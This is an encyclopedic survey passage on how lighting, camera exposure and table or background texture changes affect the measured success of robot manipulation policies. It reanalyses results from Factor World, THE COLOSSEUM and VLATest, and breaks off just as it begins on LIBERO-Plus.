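# Lighting, exposure and background texture changes in robot manipulation policy evaluations

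## How light, exposure and surface appearance reach a robot policy

Robot manipulation means using a robot arm to grasp, move and assemble objects. In much current research, a learned function called a policy controls the arm. It maps camera images, and often a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, to the arm's next movements. Researchers usually train a policy on recordings from one room, with one table and one set of lamps. A kitchen or factory has different lamps and tables, and its camera may use a different exposure. Evaluations of appearance changes measure how much a policy's success drops under such differences, and which of them cause the drop.

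Most of these tests change the pixels in the image but not the task. A mug, for example, stands where it could have stood in training, and the correct arm movement stays the same.

### Training a policy and scoring it

Most policies in these experiments learn by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task repeatedly while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until, given a recorded image, it outputs a movement close to the person's. There are often few recordings. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) trained four policies for a low-cost desktop arm on the same 50 demonstrations. *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 200 per task, all under white light.

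If the table is white in every demonstration, a policy trained to copy those demonstrations can come to depend on the table's whiteness without any increase in training error. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), on robot control in 3D-printing cells, requires that, for the same scene, the action under a new light differ from the action under a reference light by no more than a small tolerance. Demonstrations from a single lighting set-up contain nothing that would enforce this requirement.

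A diffusion policy produces movements by removing noise from a random sequence of them. An image network first condenses the camera pictures into a list of numbers. Guided by these numbers, a second network repeatedly estimates and subtracts part of the noise until a usable sequence remains. The robot carries out some or all of that sequence, takes new pictures and repeats the process. *AWM-VLA* (2026) credits the Diffusion Policy of Chi and colleagues (2023) with establishing this method for robots that act from images.

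A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on pictures and text. Developers then train it to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares three types of output stage. The first predicts movements as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts words. The second computes the movement values directly. The third uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also starts from noise. *ActionCache* (2026) notes that many recent VLAs use a diffusion-type output stage, so VLAs and diffusion policies overlap.

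A VLA differs from other policies in using a pretrained model to process the image and the instruction. In Cowling's comparison, the two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, came with weights from large earlier training, while the diffusion policy's image network started from random values and learned from the 50 demonstrations alone. The fourth policy, ACT, which predicts movements in chunks without an instruction, fell between these because its image network started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. Only tests can show whether a model that has processed millions of scenes tolerates a new lamp better, though it is natural to expect that it would.

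A test consists of rollouts, each one attempt by the robot at the task. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a distribution of starting scenes, an instruction, and a success function that scores the whole attempt 0 or 1. In Cowling's test, the score is 1 if the green ball is in the basket within 30 seconds. The success rate is the share of rollouts that score 1. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls it the dominant metric in the field and urges researchers to also report the exact conditions and the kinds of failure. The success rate alone does not show whether the arm missed the ball, dropped it or picked up the wrong one.

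### From the lamp to the pixel

The light from a lamp has an intensity, a colour and a direction. Illuminance, measured in lux, is the amount of that light falling on a surface. How much the surface reflects depends on its albedo, the share of light of each colour that it reflects, and on its angle to the lamp. A matte surface is brightest when it faces the lamp directly, and as it tilts away its brightness falls in proportion to the cosine of the angle. This variation is called shading. An object that blocks the lamp casts a shadow, which receives only ambient light, light that has bounced off the walls and ceiling and comes from all sides. Glossy surfaces also show a specular highlight, a bright mirror-like reflection of the lamp that moves across the object when the lamp or the camera moves.

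Leaving highlights and sensor noise aside, the value of a pixel is roughly

$$I_c(x) = g\Big(\min\big\{1,\; e\,w_c\,\rho_c(x)\,\big[a_c + v(x)\,d_c\,\max(0,\; n(x)\cdot l)\big]\big\}\Big)$$

where

- $x$ is a point in the scene and $c$ is the colour channel: red, green or blue;
- $\rho_c(x)$ is the albedo at that point;
- $a_c$ is the ambient light and $d_c$ the light from the lamp;
- $n(x)$ is the direction the surface faces and $l$ the direction towards the lamp, both of length one, so that their product is the cosine of the angle between them;
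- $v(x)$ is 1 where the lamp reaches the point and 0 in a cast shadow;
- $e$ is the exposure and $w_c$ the white-balance gain of the channel;
- $\min\{1,\dots\}$ is clipping and $g$ is gamma encoding.

Jin, Wang and colleagues use a fuller version that adds up light from every direction and includes surface roughness, but the short version is enough to distinguish the cases. Dimming all the light multiplies the bracket by a single number, and tinting all of it equally multiplies the bracket by three numbers, one per channel. Moving the lamp changes the bracket by an amount that varies between surfaces.

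Everything outside the bracket, apart from albedo, comes from the camera. Exposure is how much light the camera turns into pixel values. It depends on shutter time, aperture and gain (electronic amplification). *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes how a camera adjusts the gain at capture to suit the scene's brightness. Noise aside, doubling the exposure $e$ has the same effect on the image as doubling the brightness of every light in the room. White balance, as *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) defines it, scales the three colour channels to compensate for the colour of the light, so that neutral surfaces look neutral. In automatic mode the camera chooses both settings from the image, so a dark tablecloth can brighten everything else in view, and a strongly coloured one can tint it.

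The sensor's signal is proportional to light, but the pixel values in an image file are not, because gamma encoding gives dark tones more of the 256 available steps. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for a signal $z$ between 0 and 1: $12.92z$ up to 0.0031308, and $1.055z^{1/2.4} - 0.055$ above it. Under this formula, halving the light on a pure white pixel takes it from 255 to 188, not 128. The encoding also means that light adds up in the sensor signal but not in the file. *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the picture under two lamps being the sum of the pictures under each, which requires uncompressed sensor data. Averaging ordinary image files gave visibly different results.

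Clipping is the only step that destroys information outright. Suppose a white plate with albedo 0.9 sits on a table with albedo 0.8, both facing an overhead lamp, and ambient and direct light add up to 1. The formula gives pixel values of about 231 for the table and 243 for the plate. Halving the light lowers these to 170 and 179, so the plate's edge is fainter but still present. Doubling the original exposure clips both values to 255, and no later processing can recover the edge.

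Liu and colleagues measured how much such camera steps affect trained policies. They kept a simulated sensor signal fixed and varied one factor at a time: exposure, sensor noise, colour rendering, the tone curve or the number of bits per channel. Exposure had the largest effect. The VLAs worked within a limited range around the default setting, and their performance collapsed outside it. The number of bits per channel mattered least, with performance stable down to three.

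In a further test, they changed the lamps inside the simulator and left the image processing fixed. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 rollouts under normal light. Its success rate fell to 59.55% when the light was between about a sixth and a sixteenth of normal, and to 3.6% when it was darker still. Because the rate varied so much with the amount of dimming, a result for "dim light" is hard to interpret unless that amount is reported.

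### The changes that evaluators make

Eight kinds of change cover nearly all the experiments.

| Change | Usual way of making it | What it alters in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | Dim or brighten the lamps | $a$ and $d$, by one common factor |
| Light colour | Coloured LEDs, warmer or cooler bulbs | $a_c$ and $d_c$, by a different factor per channel |
| Light direction | Move a lamp, or light from one side only | $l$, and with it shading, shadows and highlights |
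| Shadows | Block a lamp, or switch shadow rendering on | $v$ |
| Exposure | Change shutter or gain, or rescale the finished image | $e$, or an imitation of it after encoding |
| Table texture | Tablecloth, or a new surface image in a simulator | $\rho$ on the table |
| Wall or backdrop | Curtain, poster, new wall surface | $\rho$ behind the workspace |
| Object colour | Repaint or replace the object | $\rho$ on the object |

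Gao and colleagues classify changes by how they affect a policy's inputs and its correct output. A change is visual if the images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Lighting, surface texture and object colour count as visual only, so the correct action stays the same. They group lighting with blur and contrast as changes that simple image operations can imitate. Such operations imitate a dimmed room well but are rather poor at imitating a lamp moved to the side.

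Real tests seldom change only one factor in the table at a time. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) has two lighting conditions. In one, the experimenters dimmed the usual lights. In the other, they added a bulb in front of the robot, which cast shadows across the workspace. The second condition changes intensity, direction and shadow together. Two studies that disagree about "lighting" may therefore have tested different things.

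Changing an object's colour is a purely visual change if the instruction doesn't mention colour, as when a blue mug replaces a red one and the robot is told to pick up the mug. When the instruction names the colour, the colour is part of the task, and Gao and colleagues put this case in a separate category in which image and instruction change together. Colour is also part of Cowling's task, where the robot has to take the green ball and leave two red ones.

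Coloured light can remove information that a policy needs without changing the correct action. Suppose a red cube reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue, and stands on a white table that reflects 80% of all three colours. Under a purely red lamp, both reflect the same red signal, and the cube all but disappears. A green cube and a blue cube beside it would look equally dark, so no policy could tell them apart by colour. Jin, Yang and colleagues based a cube-stacking task with a fixed colour order on this effect. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports tests in a real workspace lit with coloured LEDs, where the performance of all methods dropped notably on the two tasks that required finding particular blocks.

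Training can also make a policy less dependent on colour. A common method, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the training images so that the policy learns not to rely on these properties. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA with hue shifts wide enough to turn any colour into any other. In simulation, the resulting policy did as well on grey images as on colour ones. On one LIBERO suite, it scored 89.8% on colour images and 90.5% on grey ones, while a policy trained without jitter fell from 89.4% to 10.0%.

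On a real robot that had to choose between a red and a blue ball, the same jitter recipe gave 48.8% success under ordinary light over 80 trials, compared with 78.8% without jitter. In nine out of ten failures, the robot grasped the wrong ball. Jitter that didn't change hue gave 95.0%. The result for π0.5 was much less clear because it confused the colours however it was trained, which Watanabe and colleagues tentatively attribute to its earlier training. Still, a benchmark whose tasks never depend on colour cannot distinguish a policy that copes with coloured light from one that ignores colour.

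### Simulated light and real light

In a simulator, the evaluator edits the terms of the equation directly. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the manual of the physics simulator on which LIBERO runs, lists a direction, diffuse, ambient and specular colours, and a switch for cast shadows for each light. The evaluator can change one of these without altering the others, which is not possible in an ordinary room. The images are less realistic, however, because MuJoCo's default is Phong lighting, a simple shading formula in which light does not bounce from one object onto another, such as from a red tablecloth onto a white mug.

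Watanabe and colleagues point out that the standard LIBERO configuration turns off shadows and reflections, so they had to turn them on for their lighting tests. As a result, even the "ordinary light" condition in those tests included effects that were absent when the policies were trained.

Simulators usually don't model a camera's shutter or gain control either. Liu and colleagues note that MuJoCo outputs only finished 8-bit images. To study exposure, they had to invert the gamma and tone curves and use the result as a stand-in for sensor data. This inversion cannot restore highlights that the renderer has already clipped. Without automatic exposure, a dimmer lamp produces a darker image.

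In a real room the evaluator controls the lamps, but the camera's settings also affect the images the policy receives. Cowling switched off the artificial lights and screened the windows, which changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its level. The cameras' automatic exposure most likely compensated for nearly all of the drop in level before any policy received an image. Liu and colleagues kept the image processing constant when they ran π0.5 on four real two-arm tasks, and average success fell from 76.5% in normal light to zero in low light. A lux reading measures only the light in the room. Determining what the policy received requires the camera settings or, better, a comparison of the test images with the training images.

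### How noisy small tests are

Robot rollouts are slow, and many real-robot results rest on 10 or 20 per condition. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the success rate over $n$ rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 rollouts and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 72%. When two lighting conditions are compared, both rates are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger and the interval widens to about plus or minus 31 points. If a policy succeeds 12 times out of 20 under the old lamp and 8 times under the new one, the 20-point drop may be due to chance.

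| Rollouts per condition | 95% interval for one rate near 50% | 95% interval for the difference between two such rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points between policies, though by the table this is optimistic for success rates near 50%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% policy and a 70% one requires about 356 rollouts of each. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, it gives an error of zero, while the exact method that the survey prefers gives a lower bound of 83.2%.

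These limits often affect published comparisons. In *LEGS* (2026), on humanoid robots, the same trained policy succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with fixed camera settings and in 18 of 60 with automatic ones. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41), so it may not be an effect of the camera settings. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a worked example with 20 evaluations per policy, in which an 18-point lead still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy was worse.

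Pooling over many tasks or policies narrows the interval but no longer shows which task the change hurt. Starting both conditions from the same object positions also helps, and it helps more when the positions differ more in difficulty. They differed somewhat in Cowling's data, where outcomes at the two light levels agreed at 29 of 40 matched positions, compared with about 24 expected if the outcomes were independent.

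But much of the variation between attempts remained. Because of an operator's mistake, Cowling ran one block of ten rollouts twice, ten minutes apart in similar light. Both runs had seven successes, but their outcomes matched at only six of the ten positions, about as many as expected by chance. Cowling calculated that a test with ten rollouts per condition would detect a true drop in success rate from 70% to 40% only about one time in eight.

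## Three early benchmarks that disagreed about lighting: Factor World, THE COLOSSEUM and VLATest

In 2021, Xing, Gupta and colleagues found in *KitchenShift* that policies trained by imitation in a simulated kitchen were not robust to changes in lighting or camera view. Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 then tried to change the parts of a scene one at a time and rank the changes by how much they reduced success. Their results for lighting differed widely. Lighting was one of the easier changes in Factor World but among the three most damaging in THE COLOSSEUM. VLATest, which tested seven VLAs, did not include new tables or walls for comparison, but success fell heavily under new lighting. On a common scale, Factor World and THE COLOSSEUM differ less on lighting than these rankings suggest, and more on the table.

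### Factor World

Earlier reports often did not separate the possible causes of a failure. A robot that failed at a new kitchen counter might have done so because of the counter's appearance or its height. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, separated such factors on a real robot and in their own simulated benchmark, Factor World.

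The real robot had a wheeled base, a seven-joint arm and cameras in its head. It stood at a cabinet top with an acrylic wall behind it and had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from among others. The experimenters changed the table texture by covering the cabinet top with patterned paper, and the background by putting the same paper on the wall, so the two tests differed only in where the pattern was. They changed the lighting with bright LED lamps fitted with coloured filters, which tinted the scene and cast new shadows. They also swapped the other objects on the counter (the distractors) and turned the robot's head to change the camera's view.

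The policy used the architecture of RT-1, a Google model that turns the last six camera images and an instruction into movements encoded as discrete tokens. It learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, recorded at three tables in three locations, with the robot's head always at the same angle.

| Condition | Success rate | Count that fits the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 91.7% | 11 of 12 |
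| New background | 88.9% | 32 of 36 |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 20 of 24 |
| New distractors | 80.6% | 29 of 36 |
| New table texture and background | 55.6% | 20 of 36 |
| New table texture | 52.8% | 19 of 36 |
| New table texture and distractors | 50.0% | 18 of 36 |
| New camera angle | 45.8% | 11 of 24 |

Xie and colleagues say each rate is based on 12 trials, but 12 trials cannot produce most of these percentages. They more likely ran 12 trials per variant, for a total of 24 across the two lighting conditions and 36 across the three table textures.

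The lighting result is imprecise because there were so few trials. Success fell by 8 points, and if the baseline rests on 12 trials, the 95% interval runs from a small gain to a loss of about 30 points. The table result is firmer. Success was 36 points lower with the paper on the cabinet top than with the same paper on the wall, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Xie and colleagues attribute the small effect of new walls to the training data, which contained many backgrounds. Position in the image may matter too, since a pattern on the cabinet top surrounds the object the robot has to find.

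Factor World adds adjustable surroundings to Meta-World, an older set of simulated tasks. Xie and colleagues prepared 11 factors that can be varied and 19 tasks, including opening a drawer, turning a tap and pressing a button. Their experiments used seven factors and three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door. A small image network, trained by behaviour cloning on 84-by-84-pixel images, controlled the arm.

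The measure was the generalization gap,

$$P_T - P_F$$

where $P_T$ is the success rate in the training environments and $P_F$ the rate after factor $F$ alone has taken new values, 100 of them in each test. A training environment is one combination of values for all the factors: one table texture, one lighting level, one camera position and so on. Xie and colleagues spread 2,000 demonstrations of the first block task over 5, 20, 50 or 100 such environments. With 5 environments the largest gap was about 40 points, and with 100 every gap was below 10. As the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the improvement came from variety and not from quantity. Success in the training environments themselves fell slightly as their number grew.

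The simulated ranking resembled the real one, with lighting, distractors and backgrounds easier than table textures and camera positions. Backgrounds were relatively harder in simulation, though, ranking above both lighting and distractors in difficulty. New object textures, which the real-robot test left out, were about as hard as new camera positions.

The benchmark's design makes new lighting easier to handle than new textures. The training environments used 81 of the 162 texture images and the test environments used the other 81, so every test image was new. Lighting has a single range, with ambient and diffuse strength both between 0.2 and 0.8. A policy whose training scenes covered several levels in that range only had to interpolate between them, and the brightest setting was only four times the dimmest. The simulated lighting test is therefore much easier than coping with a lamp unlike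 any in the demonstrations.

Xie and colleagues also changed factors in pairs. They compared the success rate under both changes with the rate under the harder one alone:

$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

In simulation, this value lay between −6% and 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs, so adding the easier change made little difference. New lighting and new distractors together were slightly easier than the harder of the two alone. On the real robot, adding new distractors or a new background to a new table texture changed the success rate by less than 3 points. Xie and colleagues concluded from this that researchers can study the factors one at a time.

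The real-robot pairs are weak evidence for that conclusion. New distractors alone left 88% of the original success rate. If each change instead removed its own share of successes, new distractors and a new table texture together would leave about 46%. The measured figure was 50%, and 36 trials are too few to distinguish the two.

The rates in the table come from a policy trained with two kinds of image augmentation, random cropping and colour jitter. Random cropping cuts a slightly different window out of each training image. Colour jitter varied brightness by up to 0.125 in either direction and multiplied contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Cropping helped most with new camera angles, but it also helped with new table textures, which surprised Xie and colleagues. Colour jitter helped with table texture on the real robot, and with object, table and background textures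 in simulation. The mild lighting result therefore comes from a policy whose training images already varied in brightness and saturation.

Pretrained image encoders helped the simulated policies less. Xie and colleagues tried R3M, trained on videos of people, and CLIP, trained on captioned pictures. Policies built on either encoder did well in the training environments but much worse under new conditions. Those using R3M handled only new distractors well, and those using CLIP outperformed a network trained from scratch only on new object textures.

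Adding other kinds of robot data worked better. Only 35.2% of the real demonstrations came from the test setting, and the rest showed tasks like opening a fridge or using a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without these other demonstrations did about as well in the original scene but much worse after most of the changes. Training on a random sample of the full data set gave similar results under most changes to training on the same amount of data from the test setting, although the random sample contained far fewer demonstrations of picking things up. The exception was new distractors, where success was 44.4% against 75.0%.

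### THE COLOSSEUM

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) added 14 factors to 20 tasks from RLBench, another simulated task set. These cover the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it, the colour of the light, the colour and texture of the table, the texture of the walls, distractors, camera pose, friction and mass. Colours come from a set of 20 and textures from a set of 213. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task with none of these factors changed, then made 25 attempts at each task under each factor.

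The lighting factor, called light colour, changes the colour and intensity of the light together but keeps its direction fixed. Three directional lamps surround the scene, and all three use the same randomly drawn red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 0.5. Values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 give a dim pink light, and values near zero turn the lamps almost off.

Two of the five methods tested, PerAct and RVT, use images that record depth as well as colour. PerAct converts four such images into a grid of a million small coloured cubes and selects the cube the gripper should move to next. RVT builds a cloud of coloured points from the images and renders it from new viewpoints before choosing a target. Two simpler policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, receive only colour images and place a small trainable network on top of a frozen image encoder. The fifth method, VoxPoser, uses large pretrained models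 to plan movements and was not trained on the tasks. None of the five is a VLA or a diffusion policy.

According to Pumacay and colleagues, success fell by 30 to 50% across the factors, and distractors, object colour and lighting did the most damage. Their per-task results give a more differentiated picture. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the success rates of the two stronger policies are:

| Condition | PerAct | RVT |
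|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Background texture | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Camera pose | 36.3% | 42.2% |
| All factors together | 7.2% | 6.4% |

PerAct lost about 5 points under new lighting, and RVT lost about 10. For each policy, three other changes caused larger losses. Object colour was among them for both, lowering PerAct by 10 points and RVT by 18. Table texture caused PerAct's largest loss but had no measurable effect on RVT, and new walls hardly affected either policy.

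Differences of a few points between factors are weak evidence that one matters more than another. With 25 attempts on each of 20 tasks, random variation between attempts makes the difference between two entries in a column uncertain by about 4 points either way, and PerAct's loss under new light is only just larger than that. Each policy was also trained only once, and some entries are hard to explain as effects of appearance. PerAct opened the drawer in 28% of attempts in the unchanged scene and 80% with a new table colour. RVT put the meat on the grill in 12% of attempts normally and 40% with everything changed at once.

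The two policies with frozen encoders succeeded too rarely to support a ranking, averaging about 3% in the unchanged scene. New light lowered MVP-MLP's success rate from 3.4% to 1.6%, a relative loss of about half but only about nine fewer successes in 500 attempts. Pumacay and colleagues rely on numbers of this size when they describe light colour as one of the worst factors for policies that use only colour images. VoxPoser succeeded at only two of the 20 tasks. In new light, its success rate fell from 76% to 60% on one and rose from 32% to 40% on the other.

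Changing everything at once reduced success by at least 75% for the trained policies. This seems to contradict Factor World's finding that adding a second change makes little difference, because if only the hardest change counted, PerAct would have kept about 23% and RVT about 19%. Multiplying the shares of successes that remain after each of the seven changes in the table gives about 10% for PerAct and 6% for RVT, which is much closer to the measured results. This check is rough because the combined condition also included new sizes and other changes, but it suggests that the losses accumulate and that pairs of mostly mild changes, like those in Factor World, are a poor guide to what happens when everything changes at once.

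Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all factors active. Its success rate under those conditions rose by 21 points but stayed below the 34.5% it reached in the unchanged scene. Part of the loss therefore comes from the changes making the tasks harder, rather than from their being unfamiliar.

#### The check on a real robot

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real arm viewed by one depth camera. They trained PerAct on five demonstrations per task and separately trained a simulated counterpart on the same four tasks. They tested two real-world variants of each factor, using a colour-changing spotlight to vary the lighting. Each test consisted of three runs of ten attempts.

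A new object colour was by far the most harmful change on the real robot. It reduced the success rate by 82.6% relative to the unperturbed rate, often because the robot misjudged the position and angle at which to grasp. A new object size raised the success rate by 4.3%, also in relative terms. With five demonstrations per task and two alternative colours, red and blue, the policy had very little experience of colour. The spotlight had a related effect because it could strongly alter an object's apparent colour.

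Pumacay and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 0.614 as evidence that the simulator predicts reality. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in real success rates that a straight-line fit to the simulated rates accounts for. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for several factors, including light colour, background texture and table colour, but only about 0.5 for object colour, table texture and camera pose. Each data point was one run on one task, so a high value mainly means that tasks which were easy in simulation were also easy in reality under the same change. It does not test whether the factors rank in the same order. The direct comparison is more useful for that purpose, and it showed that simulated and real success differed by less than 5% under new light, new table colours and new table textures.

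In a second check, Pumacay and colleagues compared success rates under combined changes, such as new light, a new table texture, distractors and a new object size, with those in natural scenes like a workbench or a dining table. They report $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.83 for two of the three combinations, and 0.01 for distractors with new light. Each value rests on only five pairs of success rates, and $R^2$ doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. Recalculating from the listed rates gives negative correlations for the two high values (about −0.87 and −0.91), so success in the natural scene tended to be lower when success in the matching test was higher. The results therefore don't show that the tests agree with the natural scenes, though five pairs are too few to prove much in either direction.

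#### Later results on the same benchmark

Newer policies show smaller drops in performance. The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) lists average decreases across the factors of 17.3% for PerAct, 14.5% for RVT and 4.3% for the more recent SAM2Act. *BridgeVLA* (2025) describes a VLA that converts depth images into views from the top, front and right and marks the next gripper position on them. The model averaged 64.0% success on the benchmark, 7.3 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. *BridgeVLA++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of past observations and reports that this matched or improved the original results.

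*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is more suitable for current VLAs than the first version. The paper criticises that version for its slow simulator, which limited the number of attempts, and for focusing on policies that predict only a few key positions. The new benchmark has 28 tasks in a faster simulator, ManiSkill, with 200 attempts for each combination of task and change. In the paper's tests, π0.5 generalised better than ACT across the visual changes. Light colour is still the only lighting factor.

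### VLATest

The third benchmark, *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first appeared in 2024 and tested VLAs specifically. It generated random scenes in the ManiSkill2 simulator and ran seven models in them: RT-1 at three stages of training, its multi-robot version RT-1-X, two sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA, by far the largest at 7.6 billion parameters. The four tasks were to pick up an object, move one object near another, put one on another, and put one into another. The models were trained on recordings of real robots, so even the default simulated scene was unfamiliar to some degree. Wang and colleagues used a version of the simulator with more realistic images to reduce this difference.

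Under the original lighting, the models in VLATest passed only 1,434 of 28,000 attempts, or about 5%, with 1,000 scenes per task. VLATest then reran only the successful attempts, three times each, multiplying or dividing the light intensity by a random factor of up to 20. On average, 878.4 of the 1,434 passed again.

This is the source of the benchmark's main lighting figure, 61.3%. It is a share of the scenes a model had already passed, not a success rate over all scenes. It also isn't a net change, because Wang and colleagues did not re-run the failed scenes, some of which the model might have passed in different light.

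Selecting only successes is also a problem because, if some passes were lucky, some of those scenes would fail a repeat even under identical light. In the extreme case where a model has the same 2% chance of passing every scene, only 2% of its passed scenes would pass again. Wang and colleagues ran each scene once in default light, so they did not measure this effect. Luck may explain much of the loss for Octo, which kept fewer than one in five of its passes. Luck probably matters less for RT-1 and OpenVLA. On the task of moving one object near another, OpenVLA passed all 127 of its scenes in all three repeats, and one version of RT-1 did the same with its 109.

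That perfect record is odd. Across all models, 95% of the passed scenes in this task were passed again under the new light, compared with 45% in the task of picking up an object. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The simulator's lighting control may have changed the images less in those scenes, or the task may tolerate less precise movements. Excluding this task lowers the overall share from 61% to 47%.

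The mix of tasks also affects the comparison between models, as the per-task counts show:

| Model | Scenes passed in default light | Still passed in new light | Picking up only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 1,000 training steps | 21 | 70% | 10% of 7 |
| RT-1, 58,000 steps | 391 | 64% | 50% of 282 |
| RT-1, 400,000 steps | 444 | 59% | 47% of 344 |
| RT-1-X | 279 | 57% | 40% of 195 |
| Octo-small | 54 | 17% | 0% of 8 |
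| Octo-base | 28 | 19% | no scenes |
| OpenVLA | 217 | 82% | 36% of 59 |

Two entries differ from the published totals of 51.1% for the middle version of RT-1 and 77.9% for OpenVLA. Those totals do not match the sums of the task counts.

Wang and colleagues call OpenVLA the most robust model and suggest this is because its image encoders were trained on a large and varied set of images. But more than half of the scenes OpenVLA passed came from the task that lighting hardly affected. When picking up objects, it kept a smaller share of its passes than RT-1-X and the two longer-trained versions of RT-1, though it kept all 31 of its passes in the two placing tasks. These results give at most weak support to the idea that large-scale pretraining protects a policy from lighting changes.

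Brighter light caused more failures than dimmer light. Even when the intensity rose by a factor of less than 2.5, the models still passed only about 70% of scenes. They passed fewer than half above a factor of 7.5 and about 40% above a factor of 8. When the light was dimmed to 0.15 of its normal intensity, they still passed about 60%. Clipping is a likely reason for the difference, since it erases edges that dimming only makes fainter.

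Wang and colleagues also re-ran the same 1,434 scenes with the camera rotated by at most 5 degrees and moved by at most 5 centimetres, and only 34.0% passed. These small camera changes lowered the models' pass rate more than changing the brightness by a factor of up to twenty in either direction.

### What the disagreement consists of

The benchmarks disagree partly because they report drops in success rate differently. The table below shows the share of the original success rate that remained after each change. For VLATest, it shows the share of originally passed scenes that the policy passed again after the change, which is a harsher measure.

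| Change | Factor World, real robot | THE COLOSSEUM, PerAct | THE COLOSSEUM, RVT | VLATest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 91% | 84% | 78% | 61% |
| Background texture | 97% | 97% | 106% | – |
| Table texture | 58% | 67% | 104% | – |
| Object colour | – | 70% | 60% | – |
| Distractors | 88% | 79% | 43% | – |
| Camera pose | 50% | 105% | 97% | 34% |

Lighting changes caused nearly the same losses in the first two studies, at 8 percentage points in Factor World's real-robot test and 5 and 10 in THE COLOSSEUM. Lighting looks mild in Factor World partly because a new table texture and a new camera angle each caused losses of around 40 points. In THE COLOSSEUM, a new camera pose barely affected PerAct and RVT, since both rebuild the scene in three dimensions from cameras whose position is known, so lighting ranks higher there. A factor's rank therefore depends on the other factors tested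 and on how the policy processes its images, even when the loss from that factor stays the same.

New walls had little effect in either study. The results differ for new table textures, which lowered success by 39 points for the RT-1 policy and 11 for PerAct but did not lower it for RVT. Depth measurements may help, because a patterned tabletop is still flat, but PerAct also received depth and its success still fell by a third. The two studies also used different patterns, and neither study reports how much a pattern changed the image.

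The three benchmarks changed the lighting by very different amounts. Factor World's simulated lights stayed within a fourfold range that the training scenes already covered. THE COLOSSEUM replaced constant training light with a random, usually dim tint, and VLATest multiplied or divided the intensity by up to 20. The losses grow in the same order. Lighting caused some of the smallest losses in Factor World's simulation, while in VLATest the policies failed more than a third of the scenes they had passed under the original lighting. The size of the change may explain much of the difference, although the policies and tasks also varied.

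Training differed just as much. Factor World's real-robot RT-1 policy was trained on over 100,000 demonstrations from several locations, with random changes in brightness and saturation. PerAct and RVT were trained on 100 demonstrations per task under one set of lamps, and THE COLOSSEUM mentions no colour jitter. Factor World's real camera may also have offset part of the brightness change through automatic exposure, whereas the simulated cameras in the other two benchmarks recorded the full change.

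None of the three isolated the effect of light direction. THE COLOSSEUM and VLATest changed the light's colour or intensity without moving the lamps. Xie and colleagues' LED lamps cast new shadows on the real robot, but their filters changed the colour at the same time, and the results combine both conditions into a single figure of 20 successes in 24 attempts.

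## LIBERO-Plus: ten vision-language-action models under changed lights and backgrounds

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under both new lighting and new backgrounds. VLATest had tested VLAs without changing the table or walls, which THE COLOSSEUM had done only for other kinds of policy. Some of the lighting variants in LIBERO-Plus also move the lamp. In the first analysis, the models lost an average of 30 points under new lighting and 23 under new backgrounds, but individual losses ranged from 3 to 72 points. Fei and colleagues published a revised version at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, and developers of new VLAs now often report scores on the benchmark.

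### How the benchmark edits a scene

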